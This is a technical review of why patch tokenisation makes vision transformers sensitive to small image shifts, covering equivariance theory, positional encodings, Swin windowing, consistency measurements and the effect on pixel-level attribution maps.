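# Patch tokenisation, translation equivariance and pixel-level explanations in vision transformers

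## Vision transformers, image shifts and attribution maps

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into a fixed grid of square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) showed that this design could match or beat the best image classifiers of the time, and it has since become standard. An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel or patch for its part in a prediction, and is a common tool for inspecting such a network. A radiologist might use one to check that a classifier relies on the lesion and not on a label in the corner of the film.

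The patch grid stays fixed when the image content moves, so shifting an image by a few pixels changes what every patch contains. This may change the prediction, the attribution map, or both. The grid can also leave a visible pattern in the map.

### From pixels to a class score

ViT-B/16, named by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, cuts an image into square patches that do not overlap. The "B" stands for the Base size and the "16" for the side of a patch in pixels. A colour photograph 224 pixels high and 224 wide contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, three colour values per pixel. The model cuts it into 14 rows and 14 columns, which gives 196 patches. In general, an image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of side P. Each patch in this example holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the model arranges in a single row.

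The model then multiplies every row by the same learned matrix E. The product is a vector of D numbers, the token for that patch. In ViT-B, D happens to equal the number of pixel values in a patch, 768, but ViT-L turns the same 768 values into 1,024 numbers. Patch tokenisation consists of cutting the image into patches and embedding them. The grid starts at the top left corner of the array whatever the picture shows. Because all 196 patches share E, the same weights multiply the top left pixel of every patch.

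In front of the patch tokens the model places one more learned vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and ends up as the summary of the whole image. To each of the 197 tokens it adds a positional encoding, a learned vector for that place in the sequence:

z₀ = [x_class; x₁E; x₂E; … ; x_N E] + E_pos

Without E_pos, the layers that follow would have no information about the patches' layout, because self-attention, a transformer's central operation, does not take the order of tokens into account. Karella, Harmanec and colleagues (2024) point out in *Harmformer* that shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the output tokens. The encodings contain no information about two-dimensional position when training starts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches close together had similar encodings, as did patches in the same row or column.

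Twelve layers of identical build follow. Each begins with self-attention, which computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens by dot product, and a softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The output for that token is the sum of all the values under those weights. In matrix form, with D_h for the length of a query,

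A = softmax(qkᵀ / √D_h), SA(z) = Av.

ViT-B runs twelve of these "heads" in parallel, each on 64 numbers, and merges their outputs. A small two-layer network (the MLP) then processes each token separately. Each of these two steps first normalises its input, then adds its result to the token instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a classifier computes one score per class from the class token alone.

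Vision transformers use coarse patches to limit the computation needed for attention, which compares every token with every other. For 196 tokens, that makes 38,416 comparisons per head. If each of the 50,176 pixels were its own token, there would be about 2.5 billion, or 65,536 times as many. The computation therefore grows quickly as patches get smaller.

### Convolution and stride

Before 2020 most image classifiers were convolutional networks, and they remain the usual point of comparison. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes a convolution as sliding a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position, the convolution multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, using the same weights throughout.

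A one-dimensional example shows why this suits moving images. A kernel that subtracts from each number its right-hand neighbour turns the strip 0, 0, 5, 1, 0, 0 into 0, −5, 4, 1, 0. If the content moves one place to the right, the strip becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, 1, 0 and the output becomes 0, 0, −5, 4, 1, which has the same values shifted one place to the right.

In this example the kernel moves one step at a time. The length of the step is the stride. For an input of width i, a kernel of width k and a stride s, with no padding at the edges, the output has

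o = ⌊(i − k)/s⌋ + 1

positions, where the brackets mean rounding down. A kernel of width 3 on an input of width 5 gives three outputs at stride 1 and two at stride 2. Dumoulin and Visin offer another way to think of it, which is more useful for what follows: a convolution with stride s is a convolution with stride 1 that keeps only one output in every s and discards the rest. The patch embedding of a ViT is itself a convolution of this kind, as Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023), in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, observe, with kernel and stride both equal to the patch size. For ViT-B/16 the formula gives ⌊(224 − 16)/16⌋ + 1 = 14 positions along each axis, as it should.

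Dosovitskiy and colleagues acknowledged that a ViT has very little of the locality and translation equivariance built into each layer of a convolutional network. When they trained ViTs on mid-sized datasets such as ImageNet without strong regularisation, accuracy was a few percentage points below that of comparable convolutional networks. They found that ViTs were more accurate when trained on 14 to 300 million images, and concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". This result concerns accuracy and doesn't show how a trained ViT responds when an image is shifted.

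### Equivariance and invariance

Two properties describe good behaviour under movement. Write T for the operation that shifts an image by some number of whole pixels, and f for a network or any part of one. The function f is shift-invariant if its output does not change at all when the input shifts,

f(T(x)) = f(x),

and shift-equivariant if its output shifts in the same way and is otherwise unchanged,

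f(T(x)) = T(f(x)).

Both equations must hold for every image x and every shift T.

Whether a model should be invariant or equivariant to translation depends on its task. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) use the example of a cat that moves one pixel to the right. A classifier should be invariant, giving the same probability of "cat" as before. A segmentation model labels every pixel as cat or background, so its outline of the cat should also move one pixel to the right, which makes equivariance the right property for this task.

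The equation for equivariance is hard to apply when output and input differ in size. A ViT-B/16 turns 224 pixels into 14 tokens along each axis. A shift of 16 pixels corresponds to a shift of one token, but a shift of one pixel would correspond to a sixteenth of a token, and the token grid has no such position. The general definition in Karella and colleagues therefore allows the output operation to differ from the input operation it matches. Invariance is the special case in which the output operation does nothing. For layers that shrink their input, *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) similarly accepts a shift of either one position or none when the ideal output shift is half a position.

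A stack of equivariant layers is itself equivariant. Summing or averaging its output over all positions gives an invariant result, because the total does not depend on where the values sit. A classifier built this way is therefore invariant, but if any layer before the average is not equivariant, invariance is no longer guaranteed.

### Cyclic shifts and real ones

An image has edges, so a definition of "shift" has to settle what happens there. A cyclic shift wraps the pixels that leave one side round to the other. On a strip of N pixels, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues write it as

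(Sx)[n] = x[(n + 1) mod N],

which turns a, b, c, d into b, c, d, a. No pixel disappears, and a further cyclic shift can undo the move exactly. Proofs of equivariance usually assume shifts of this kind for that reason.

Unlike a cyclic shift, panning a camera or moving a crop window removes a strip of the scene at one border and brings in new content at the other. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues test these "standard" shifts alongside cyclic ones. On the small images of the CIFAR datasets, they fill the gap with zeros. On ImageNet, they shift the larger picture and then cut a 224 by 224 window from its centre, so the borders are realistic and no filler is needed. They warn that perfect agreement between shifted copies is no longer guaranteed under standard shifts, even for a network proven to be cyclically equivariant.

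Cyclic and real shifts cannot replace each other as tests. A cyclic shift keeps all the pixel values, so a changed output must come from the way the network handles position. However, it creates an unnatural seam where the old left and right edges meet, and it may split an object across the two sides of the frame. A real shift avoids the seam but slightly changes the image content. Shifting a 224-pixel-wide image sideways by five pixels replaces about 2% of it. If the new strip includes a tail or a wheel, a changed prediction may be sensible. Real movement also isn't limited to whole pixels, so *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) also studies fractional shifts, where the new pixel values must be interpolated from the old ones.

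### Families of attribution method

Attribution methods take a trained network, an image x and usually one class, whose score is S(x), and distribute credit for that score over the image. They define credit in quite different ways. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) surveys most of the families of methods below before proposing its own.

The simplest map is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the score changes as pixel i changes. Input-times-gradient multiplies this by the pixel's value, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. These products add up exactly to the score in a purely linear model, but generally not in a deep network.

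Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image, so that the pixel scores add up to the difference between S at the image and S at the baseline. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in raw gradient maps by averaging the gradients of many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a layer inside the network by the gradients of the class score and combines them into one map of important regions. The map's resolution is limited to that of the layer, which is 14 by 14 patches in a plain ViT.

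Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network to the pixels. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. The division rules vary by layer type, and AttnLRP, a version for transformers, adds rules for the softmax inside attention.

Attention-based maps use the attention weights A that the model already computes. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace how information from each patch reaches the class token. Raw attention is noisy and need not differ between classes, so later methods, such as Chefer and colleagues' method, weight it by gradients of the class score. These maps assign one score to each patch.

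Masking methods treat the network as a black box. They cover part of the image, run the model again and record how far the score falls. This directly tests the effect of removing that part, but covering the 196 patches one at a time takes 196 extra runs, and the result can depend on what replaces the covered pixels.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and LRP can all assign a separate score to every pixel. In a ViT, however, these methods compute each score by propagating backwards through the shared matrix E, so the patch grid can be visible in the attribution map.

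### Why a changed map is hard to interpret

Wróbel and colleagues rotated an image by 5 degrees, moved it 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically, and compared the attribution maps before and after for a ViT with 16-pixel patches. AttnLRP and LeGrad, a gradient method that works on the attention maps, highlighted different features in the two versions, while the maps from their own method changed less. This single example, chosen to show off the new method, shows that the change can be large enough to see, but because the image was also rotated, we can't tell how much the shift contributed.

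Suppose a classifier reports a probable lesion on a chest scan, and the attribution map is brightest over a spot in the left lung. A clinician then re-crops the scan by five pixels to remove a black margin. The reported probability barely changes, but the brightest spot now lies over a rib. Because five is not a multiple of the patch width of 16 pixels, the crop has changed the patch phase, the offset between grid and content, from 0 to 5, and every token contains a different mix of tissue. The network may now rely on the rib, or it may rely on the same tissue as before while the map has shifted with the grid. The clinician can't tell which from the two maps.

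## How cutting an image into patches breaks shift-equivariance

A ViT computes its tokens by convolution, which is shift-equivariant when the kernel moves one pixel at a time. The five-pixel crop of the chest scan changed every token because the ViT's kernel moves a whole patch at a time. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) call this first layer a "patchify stem" and contrast it with the usual start of a convolutional network, a small stack of 3 by 3 kernels that move two pixels at a time. Those kernels overlap from one step to the next, but a 16 by 16 kernel that moves 16 pixels at a time does not. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the patchify stem makes ViTs hard to train. They did not study shifts, but the same stride determines which image shifts move the tokens without changing their values.

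### Keeping one output in P

Consider a single row of N pixels with cyclic edges, and a patch length P that divides N. Each column of the embedding matrix E then holds P weights, w[0] to w[P−1], and produces one of the D numbers in every token. Sliding these weights along the row one pixel at a time gives N outputs,

y[n] = w[0]·x[n] + w[1]·x[n+1] + … + w[P−1]·x[n+P−1],

where an index past the end of the row wraps round to the start. When the content moves d pixels to the right, y moves d places to the right and is otherwise unchanged. The patch embedding keeps only the outputs at the left edge of each patch:

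t[j] = y[Pj], for j = 0, 1, …, N/P − 1.

In practice a ViT computes only the outputs it keeps, but the tokens are the same as if it computed every output and then discarded some, and Michaeli and Soudry analyse the layer in these two steps. The discarding breaks equivariance because the kept positions stay fixed when y shifts.

With a patch length of 4, the signal (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) splits into the patches (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0). Weighting the pixels in each patch by (1, 2, 3, 4) and summing gives the tokens 4 and 1. After a cyclic shift of one pixel to the right, the patches are (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), and the tokens are 0 and 3, which is not a reordering of 4 and 1. A shift of four pixels only swaps the original tokens, giving 1 and 4.

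The full set of stride-1 outputs shows where these numbers come from. The patch embedding always keeps the first and the fifth:

| Shift to the right | Stride-1 outputs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 4, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 4, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0, 5 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 4, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 0, 7 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 4, 7, 5, 3 | 1, 4 |

In the unshifted signal, the boundary between the patches falls between the two bright pixels. After shifts of one, two and three pixels, both lie inside the second patch, but its token is 3, 5 and 7 respectively because the pixels are multiplied by different weights each time. An object can therefore stay inside one patch and still produce a different token when it moves.

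Averaging the tokens doesn't remove the effect of the shift. The average of all eight stride-1 outputs is 2.5 at every shift, but the average of the two tokens is 2.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 at successive shifts. If y varied slowly along the row, the discarded outputs would resemble the kept ones and the tokens would change little, but the learned weights may not produce such a smooth output. In signal processing, the distortion caused by discarding these outputs is called aliasing, and it also occurs in convolutional networks with strides.

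### Patch phase

Any shift d consists of q whole patches and a remainder r between 0 and P − 1, so that d = Pq + r. After a shift of d pixels to the right, the token in place j is

t_d[j] = y[Pj − d] = y[P(j − q) − r].

The remainder r determines which of the original outputs the patch embedding keeps, and q determines only their positions. When r is zero, t_d[j] = t[j − q], so the shift only reorders the tokens. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues prove a general lemma that shifting a row by any distance produces only P sets of tokens, up to a cyclic shift of their order. In the example, shifts of five, six and seven pixels give the tokens (3, 0), (5, 0) and (7, 0), which are the pairs for one, two and three pixels with the tokens in each pair swapped.

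*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) defines the phase of the patch grid as a pair of offsets, (d_x, d_y), one along each axis. Each offset is a remainder modulo the patch width P, so it ranges from 0 to P − 1, and there are P² possible phases, or 256 for 16-pixel patches. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 possible cyclic shifts, counting the shift by zero. Only 196 of them are multiples of 16 along both axes, and the other 99.6% change the phase. When the shift is not cyclic, even a multiple of 16 preserves the tokens only approximately. If a camera pans by exactly 16 pixels, 13 of the 14 columns of patches keep their contents and one column is new.

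Overlapping kernels alone do not change this count. The convolutional stem that Xiao and colleagues propose also reduces 224 pixels to 14 positions, through several steps of stride two, so its total stride is still 16. Its outputs may change more gently between phases, but away from the edges, equivariance is still guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 16.

Moving the patch grid slightly can greatly affect how well a model handles fine detail. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from images of pages. The experimenters made each page image 16 pixels smaller than its canvas, then moved it across the canvas in two-pixel steps, up to the width of one patch, so that nothing left the frame. In the range of text density where accuracy fluctuated, nearly every page with a high error had some offset at which the error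 fell almost to zero. Choosing the best of many offsets would lower the error somewhat even if the offset had only a random effect, but a fall to almost zero means that the model could read the page and that the original position of the grid had prevented it. The proposed explanation is that the grid had cut characters into pieces.

*Grid2Matrix* (2026) supports this with a different test. It used 512-by-512-pixel images of coloured grids and varied the number of cells. A grid of 32 by 32 cells puts exactly one cell in each 16-pixel patch, while a grid of 48 by 48 puts one and a half cells along each side of a patch. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the outputs of a frozen network, recovered a cell more accurately when it lay inside one patch than when a patch boundary cut through it. Changing the number of cells also changed their size, but size alone does not explain why neighbouring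 grid sizes sometimes gave quite different accuracies.

Such experiments are easiest to interpret when they vary r and hold q fixed. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) placed the same visual content at different locations on a background and found that the internal representations of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL still differed by location in the later layers of the vision encoder. Such a move can change both the contents of the patches and their positions in the image, and these two changes affect the rest of the network differently.

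### What attention can and cannot absorb

Suppose that a shift has changed only the order of the tokens. Write the reordering as a permutation matrix Π, which has a single 1 in every row and column. Queries, keys and values change order with the tokens, so the attention scores become Πqkᵀ Πᵀ. The softmax treats each row separately and doesn't depend on the order of entries within it, so the attention matrix A becomes ΠAΠᵀ. The output is then

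SA(Πz) = (ΠAΠᵀ)(Πv) = ΠAv = Π SA(z),

because ΠᵀΠ is the identity. The MLP and layer normalisation process every token by itself, so they also give the same results in the new order. Ding and colleagues accordingly list normalisation, MLP layers and global self-attention as the shift-equivariant parts of the network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had named only the MLP layers as both local and translationally equivariant. The two accounts are compatible, since attention over the whole image can be equivariant without being local.

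The class token combines information from the patch tokens through a weighted sum, so their order does not affect the result. A plain ViT without positional encoding therefore gives exactly the same class scores after a cyclic shift of 16 pixels. Shuffling the patches also leaves the scores unchanged, which is why ViTs need positional encodings.

A one-pixel shift of the image is also a permutation, but of pixels rather than patches. Karella and colleagues attribute the failure of shift-equivariance to this difference, since attention is equivariant to permutations of patches. When the content moves one pixel sideways, 16 of the 256 pixels in each patch move into the neighbouring patch and 16 others replace them. The remaining 240 stay in the same patch but move over by one column, so they too are multiplied by different weights in E.

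Cutting an image into patches can break shift-equivariance without losing any information. ViT-B keeps only 196 of the 50,176 positions at which it could have placed its kernel, but each token contains as many numbers as its patch. If E is invertible, the tokens determine every pixel, and for each cyclic shift a fixed linear map turns the old tokens into the new ones. An invertible patch embedding on its own is therefore equivariant under the general definition, which allows any linear map on the output side. But this map mixes the contents of neighbouring tokens. Attention and the MLP commute with reorderings of tokens but not, in general, with such mixtures, so the linear relation between old and new tokens is lost in the first transformer layer.

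If each patch were a single pixel, every shift of the image would reorder the tokens, but attention would require far more computation. Karella and colleagues note that earlier equivariant transformers reduced this computation by restricting attention to a small neighbourhood of each pixel, but the first layers then extract little because nearby pixels are so similar. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026) add in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* that such methods can handle only low-resolution images and generally perform worse than modern ViTs.

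Fu and colleagues study quarter-turn rotations and reflections, under which patch embedding preserves even less equivariance than under translation. A quarter turn maps a square grid of patches onto itself, but it also rotates the contents of every patch, so the pixels are multiplied by different weights. Translation by a multiple of the patch size P moves each patch without changing its contents.

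### Positional encodings

An absolute positional encoding removes the equivariance to shifts by multiples of P, because the model adds a fixed vector e_j to the token in place j. After a shift by one whole patch, place j holds t[j−1] + e_j, whereas equivariance would require t[j−1] + e_{j−1}. If the encodings in the example are 10 and 20, the tokens 4 and 1 become 14 and 21. After the four-pixel shift, the tokens 1 and 4 become 11 and 24, which is not a reordering of 14 and 21.

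How much this matters depends on how heavily a trained model relies on position. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) examined four ViT-B models with absolute encodings, using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a token's vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. About 20 of the 3,840 features carried most of the positional structure, and each was tied to a band of rows or columns. Randomly exchanging these features between patches, with the image unchanged, reduced ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points, so classification clearly depends on the encodings. A shift of 16 pixels probably reduces accuracy far less, because it moves the content by only one patch and neighbouring patches have similar encodings.

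Relative encodings leave the tokens alone and add a learned number to each attention score. The number depends only on the offset between the two tokens:

softmax(qkᵀ/√D_h + B)v, with B[i, j] = b[pᵢ − pⱼ],

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two places. If both tokens move together, their offset is unchanged, and Michaeli and Soudry accordingly treat relative encodings as equivariant at the level of tokens. Ding and colleagues, who work with cyclic shifts, list the relative encoding in the Swin Transformer, a widely used ViT variant, among the parts that break equivariance. The edges of the image account for the disagreement. In a row of four tokens, the first and last occupy places 0 and 3, an offset of −3. A cyclic shift of one place to the right takes them to places 1 and 0, and the offset becomes +1. The model looks up a different number for the same pair of tokens. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues avoid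 this by counting offsets modulo the number of tokens, which makes −3 and +1 equal.

In a real shift, no tokens wrap round the edge of the image, so those that stay in the frame keep their offsets to one another. But other tokens enter and leave the frame, which changes the weighted sums that attention computes for the tokens that remain.

Many recent models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) explains that position then affects the attention score only through the difference between the two angles, and hence through the offset between the tokens. Models with rotary encodings can still carry information about absolute position. Mannes and colleagues tested four rotary ViTs, after shuffling the patch contents so that the picture could not reveal a patch's location. Four layers into the network,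 their probes identified the row and column of patches at the image border with 95 to 100% accuracy, and of interior patches with 14 to 56% accuracy, where guessing would give 7%. With all rotations switched off, the probes' accuracy fell to chance.

The border presumably provides a reference point for absolute position because a patch in the top row has no patches above it, so its offsets to other patches differ from those of a patch in the middle of the image. A rotary ViT can therefore respond to an object's position in the frame even when the object shifts by an exact multiple of the patch size. Probes establish that the positional information is present, but they don't measure how much it affects the class score.

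### Windows and merged patches

Some ViT variants place further grids on top of the patch grid. Swin divides the tokens into square windows and computes attention only within each window, which saves computation. With windows of two, the tokens a, b, c, d form the pairs {a, b} and {c, d}. After a cyclic shift by one place they form {d, a} and {b, c}, and no token shares a window with its former partner. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues point out that only shifts by a multiple of the window size preserve the windows. Swin, short for "shifted windows", moves the window borders between layers so that information can pass from one window to another, but the borders do not follow the content of the image.

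Swin also merges patches between stages. It joins the vectors of neighbouring tokens into one long vector and multiplies this by a learned matrix, which leaves fewer and longer tokens. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues prove that this is also a strided convolution, equivalent to applying the matrix to every overlapping group of neighbours and keeping only the results spaced one group length apart. The same argument therefore applies as for patch embedding, with tokens in place of pixels.

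Together, these grids leave very few shifts that preserve every grouping. Suppose patches are 4 pixels wide, windows are 7 tokens wide, and three mergings each halve the number of tokens along both axes. The first windows are then 28 pixels wide, and the last tokens are 32 pixels wide. A shift must therefore be a multiple of both 28 and 32 pixels, and the smallest is 224. On an image 224 pixels wide, a circular shift of that size leaves the image unchanged.

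Ding and colleagues identify a similar problem in Twins, a variant that alternates between attention within windows and attention over the whole image. To reduce computation in the global step, Twins computes its keys and values from a smaller set of tokens produced by strided convolution. Which tokens the layer compares therefore depends on how they line up with another fixed grid.

### Separating the causes

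An ablation by Rojas-Gomez and colleagues gives some idea of how these causes compare. They built a version of Swin-T, a small Swin model, with equivariant replacements for patch embedding, windowed attention and patch merging, then left out one replacement at a time. They tested the models on CIFAR-10 by applying two random cyclic shifts to each image and counting how often both shifted copies received the same label. Consistency was 100% for the complete model, but fell to 96.3% with ordinary patch embedding, 95.6% with ordinary windowed attention and 94.6% with ordinary patch merging. With none of the replacements, it was 83.3%.

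Ordinary patch embedding did slightly less harm than either of the other two. This ranking may not carry over to ViT-B/16, which starts from much larger patches and has neither windows nor merging. The three separate losses add up to 13.5 points, less than the 16.7-point gap between the complete model and the ordinary one, so the effects are not additive.

In a plain ViT without positional encoding, every layer after the patch embedding commutes with reorderings of the tokens. A cyclic shift by whole pixels can therefore change the class score only if it changes the set of tokens, not just their order, and this requires a change of phase. Tokenisation is thus the sole cause of shift sensitivity in such a model, and its effect depends only on the shift modulo the patch size. With an absolute positional encoding, the score can also change when the phase stays the same.

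This result depends on what counts as an equivariant layer. Ding and colleagues consider shifts by whole tokens, whereas a one-pixel shift of the image is a fraction of a token and would ideally give values between the existing ones. Michaeli and Soudry show that several standard components are not equivariant to such fractional shifts, including softmax attention, layer normalisation of each token and the nonlinear function inside the MLP. Squaring is a simple example of how a nonlinear function breaks equivariance. The midpoint of −1 and 1 is 0, which squares to 0, but the midpoint of their squares is 1. An ordinary ViT would therefore not be equivariant even if its patch embedding produced perfectly interpolated tokens, because the later layers would not preserve the interpolation. If the patch embedding instead recovered the same set of tokens at every phase, those layers could stay as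 they are.

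## How much equivariance is lost in practice, compared with convolutional networks

Michaeli and Soudry express a common view in the abstract of *Alias-Free ViT*, that ViTs are more sensitive to small translations than standard convolutional networks. The contrast holds for single layers, since a convolution with stride 1 is equivariant and patch embedding is not. But a convolutional classifier also discards positions between the pixels and the class scores, and a ViT can learn to give similar answers for shifted images. The size of the difference between complete, trained networks therefore has to be measured.

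### Why convolutional networks are only approximately equivariant

ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, reduces an image 224 pixels wide to 7 positions by halving the width five times. Four of these steps are convolutions with a stride of two, and the other is a pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The total stride is 32 pixels, twice that of ViT-B/16. With cyclic edges, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels along both axes are certain to move the final features without changing them. By the strict definition, ResNet-50 therefore has a weaker guarantee than the patch embedding of ViT-B/16, since it covers 49 of the 50,176 cyclic shifts and the patch embedding covers 196.

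An example shows how pooling breaks equivariance. Taking the larger value of each pair in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. After a cyclic shift of one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The average has doubled, so averaging over all positions at the end of the network can't remove the difference.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same failure in terms of frequencies. A row of 224 numbers can represent waves of up to 112 cycles. If a layer keeps every second number, the remaining 112 can represent only waves of up to 56 cycles. The remaining samples of a 70-cycle wave are identical to those of a wave of 112 − 70 = 42 cycles that runs the other way, so when the input moves right, the 42-cycle wave moves left. The same effect makes wheel spokes seem to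 turn backwards on film.

Nonlinear functions, which break equivariance to fractional shifts even on their own, make this worse. For example, setting every negative number to zero puts sharp corners into smooth waves. These corners contain high frequencies, which the next stride folds into lower frequencies. Even whole-pixel shifts become fractional inside the network, because one pixel is half a position after the first stride of two and a quarter after the second.

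This problem was known before ViTs existed. Michaeli and Soudry credit two papers with tracing it to aliasing: *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* by Azulay and Weiss (2018), and *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* by Zhang (2019). Zhang's remedy, BlurPool, blurs the features slightly before each downsampling step, which weakens the high frequencies that would otherwise alias. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues note that a network with BlurPool is still not exactly equivariant.

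Padding is a separate cause of lost equivariance. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros so that the kernel can reach the border. Suppose a kernel adds each number to its two neighbours, and the input is a long row of ones. The output is 3 in the interior but 2 at each end. A second layer of the same kind gives 5 at the end, 8 beside it and 9 further in. The effect of the border moves inwards by one position per layer, so the features of a uniform image come to depend on their distance from the edge. Some ViT designers use this effect to encode position. Ding and colleagues describe a positional encoding by Chu and colleagues that consists of a convolution with zero padding. Ding and colleagues make it equivariant to cyclic shifts by wrapping the image round at the edges instead.

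### Consistency of unmodified transformers

Three of the papers that propose repaired ViTs also report the prediction consistency of the ordinary versions on ImageNet. Prediction consistency is the share of images that keep their predicted label after a shift. In the table, CvT is a transformer with added convolutions, MViTv2 reduces the number of tokens in stages, and XCiT has a convolutional patch embedding and computes attention between channels instead of between tokens. The table lists the models in order of their accuracy in the cyclic test.

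| Model | Measured by | Accuracy, cyclic test | Consistency, cyclic shifts | Accuracy, cropped test | Consistency, cropped shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | Michaeli and Soudry | 70.4% | 83.7% | | |
| ViT-B | Ding and colleagues | 73.9% | 85.6% | | |
| ViT-S | Ding and colleagues | 75.5% | 86.6% | | |
| CvT-13 | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues | 77.0% | 86.9% | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| MViTv2-T | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues | 77.4% | 90.0% | 82.2% | 93.9% |
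| Swin-T | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues | 78.5% | 86.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| SwinV2-T | Rojas-Gomez and colleagues | 79.0% | 87.7% | 81.8% | 93.2% |
| Twins-B | Ding and colleagues | 80.6% | 91.3% | | |
| XCiT-Small | Michaeli and Soudry | 82.0% | 91.4% | | |

The protocols differ. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues compare two randomly shifted copies of an image with each other, while the other two papers compare the original with one shifted copy. Ding and colleagues used shifts of 0 to 15 pixels to test accuracy under random shifts, and probably used the same range to test consistency. The shifts in the consistency test were presumably cyclic, because the repaired models scored exactly 100%. The range of shifts affects consistency. In a separate test by Rojas-Gomez and colleagues, Swin-T's consistency was 92.0% for offsets of up to 8 pixels and 88.1% for offsets of up to 32.

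Cyclic shifts change the label of 9 to 16 images in every hundred, and cropped shifts change the label of 6 to 8. The two tests used differently trained models, so these figures don't show that cyclic shifts are harder. For the cyclic test, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained the models without any shifting or resizing of the images, so that any equivariance would come from the architecture. For the cropped test, they used each model's normal training, which includes random translations.

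Michaeli and Soudry found that XCiT-Nano's consistency fell from 83.7% with whole-pixel steps to 82.0% with half-pixel steps, and XCiT-Small's fell from 91.4% to 89.8%. Most of the instability is therefore already present with whole-pixel steps.

Average accuracy reflects almost none of this loss of equivariance. Random shifts reduced the accuracy of ViT-S from 75.5% to 75.0%, although 13% of its predictions changed. Some images gained the right label while others lost it, and some presumably went from one wrong label to another. Accuracy drops much more when each image is tested under its worst shift. Ding and colleagues tried 30 shifts of up to 15 pixels on each of 2,000 images and kept the worst, which left ViT-S with 53.8% accuracy and Twins-B with 62.4%. When Michaeli and Soudry tried all 169 cyclic shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, XCiT-Small fell from 82.0% to 70.9% and XCiT-Nano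 from 70.4% to 50.9%.

Segmentation gives a direct measure of equivariance because its output is an image. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues segmented two shifted copies of each picture, realigned the results and compared them pixel by pixel. With an unmodified Swin-T as its backbone, the segmentation model gave the same label to 87.3% of pixels under cyclic shifts and to 93.4% under ordinary shifts, with pixels near the border excluded in the ordinary case.

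### The comparison with trained convolutional networks

None of these three papers measured an ordinary convolutional network. Michaeli and Soudry compared transformers only with one another, so their statement that ViTs are more sensitive to shifts than convolutional networks relies on earlier literature. In their experiments, the transformers' ranking depended on the size of the shift. A plain ViT-Base lost more accuracy than XCiT, Swin-T and CvT-13 when the crop window moved by up to 6 pixels, but did better than all three when the image moved by at most one pixel, in steps of a sixth of a pixel.

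Michaeli and Soudry call this result surprising. One possible reason is patch size. A one-pixel shift replaces a sixteenth of the content in a 16-pixel patch but a quarter in Swin's 4-pixel patch. The ViT no longer has this advantage when the shift is six pixels.

Gruver and colleagues did compare the two families, with 410 trained classifiers that included convolutional networks, ViTs and Mixers, which are patch-based networks without attention. Their measure is the Lie derivative. For a classifier f and an image shifted by a distance t, it is the rate at which the output changes at the moment the shift begins:

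Lf(x) = d/dt f(T_t(x)), evaluated at t = 0.

Local equivariance error measures how fast a network's output changes as its input is shifted by an infinitesimal distance t. If the output is an image or a feature map, it is first shifted back by t. The error is the squared length of the output's derivative with respect to t, divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images. It is zero for a perfectly invariant classifier. Because the shift is infinitesimal, the measure includes the errors that nonlinear layers make for fractional shifts, which whole-pixel tests of a single layer can miss.

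Gruver and colleagues found that more accurate models had smaller equivariance errors, whatever their architecture. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks did not differ significantly from ViTs and Mixers. ViTs and Mixers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks, but this comparison suggests that was because many of them were also more accurate.

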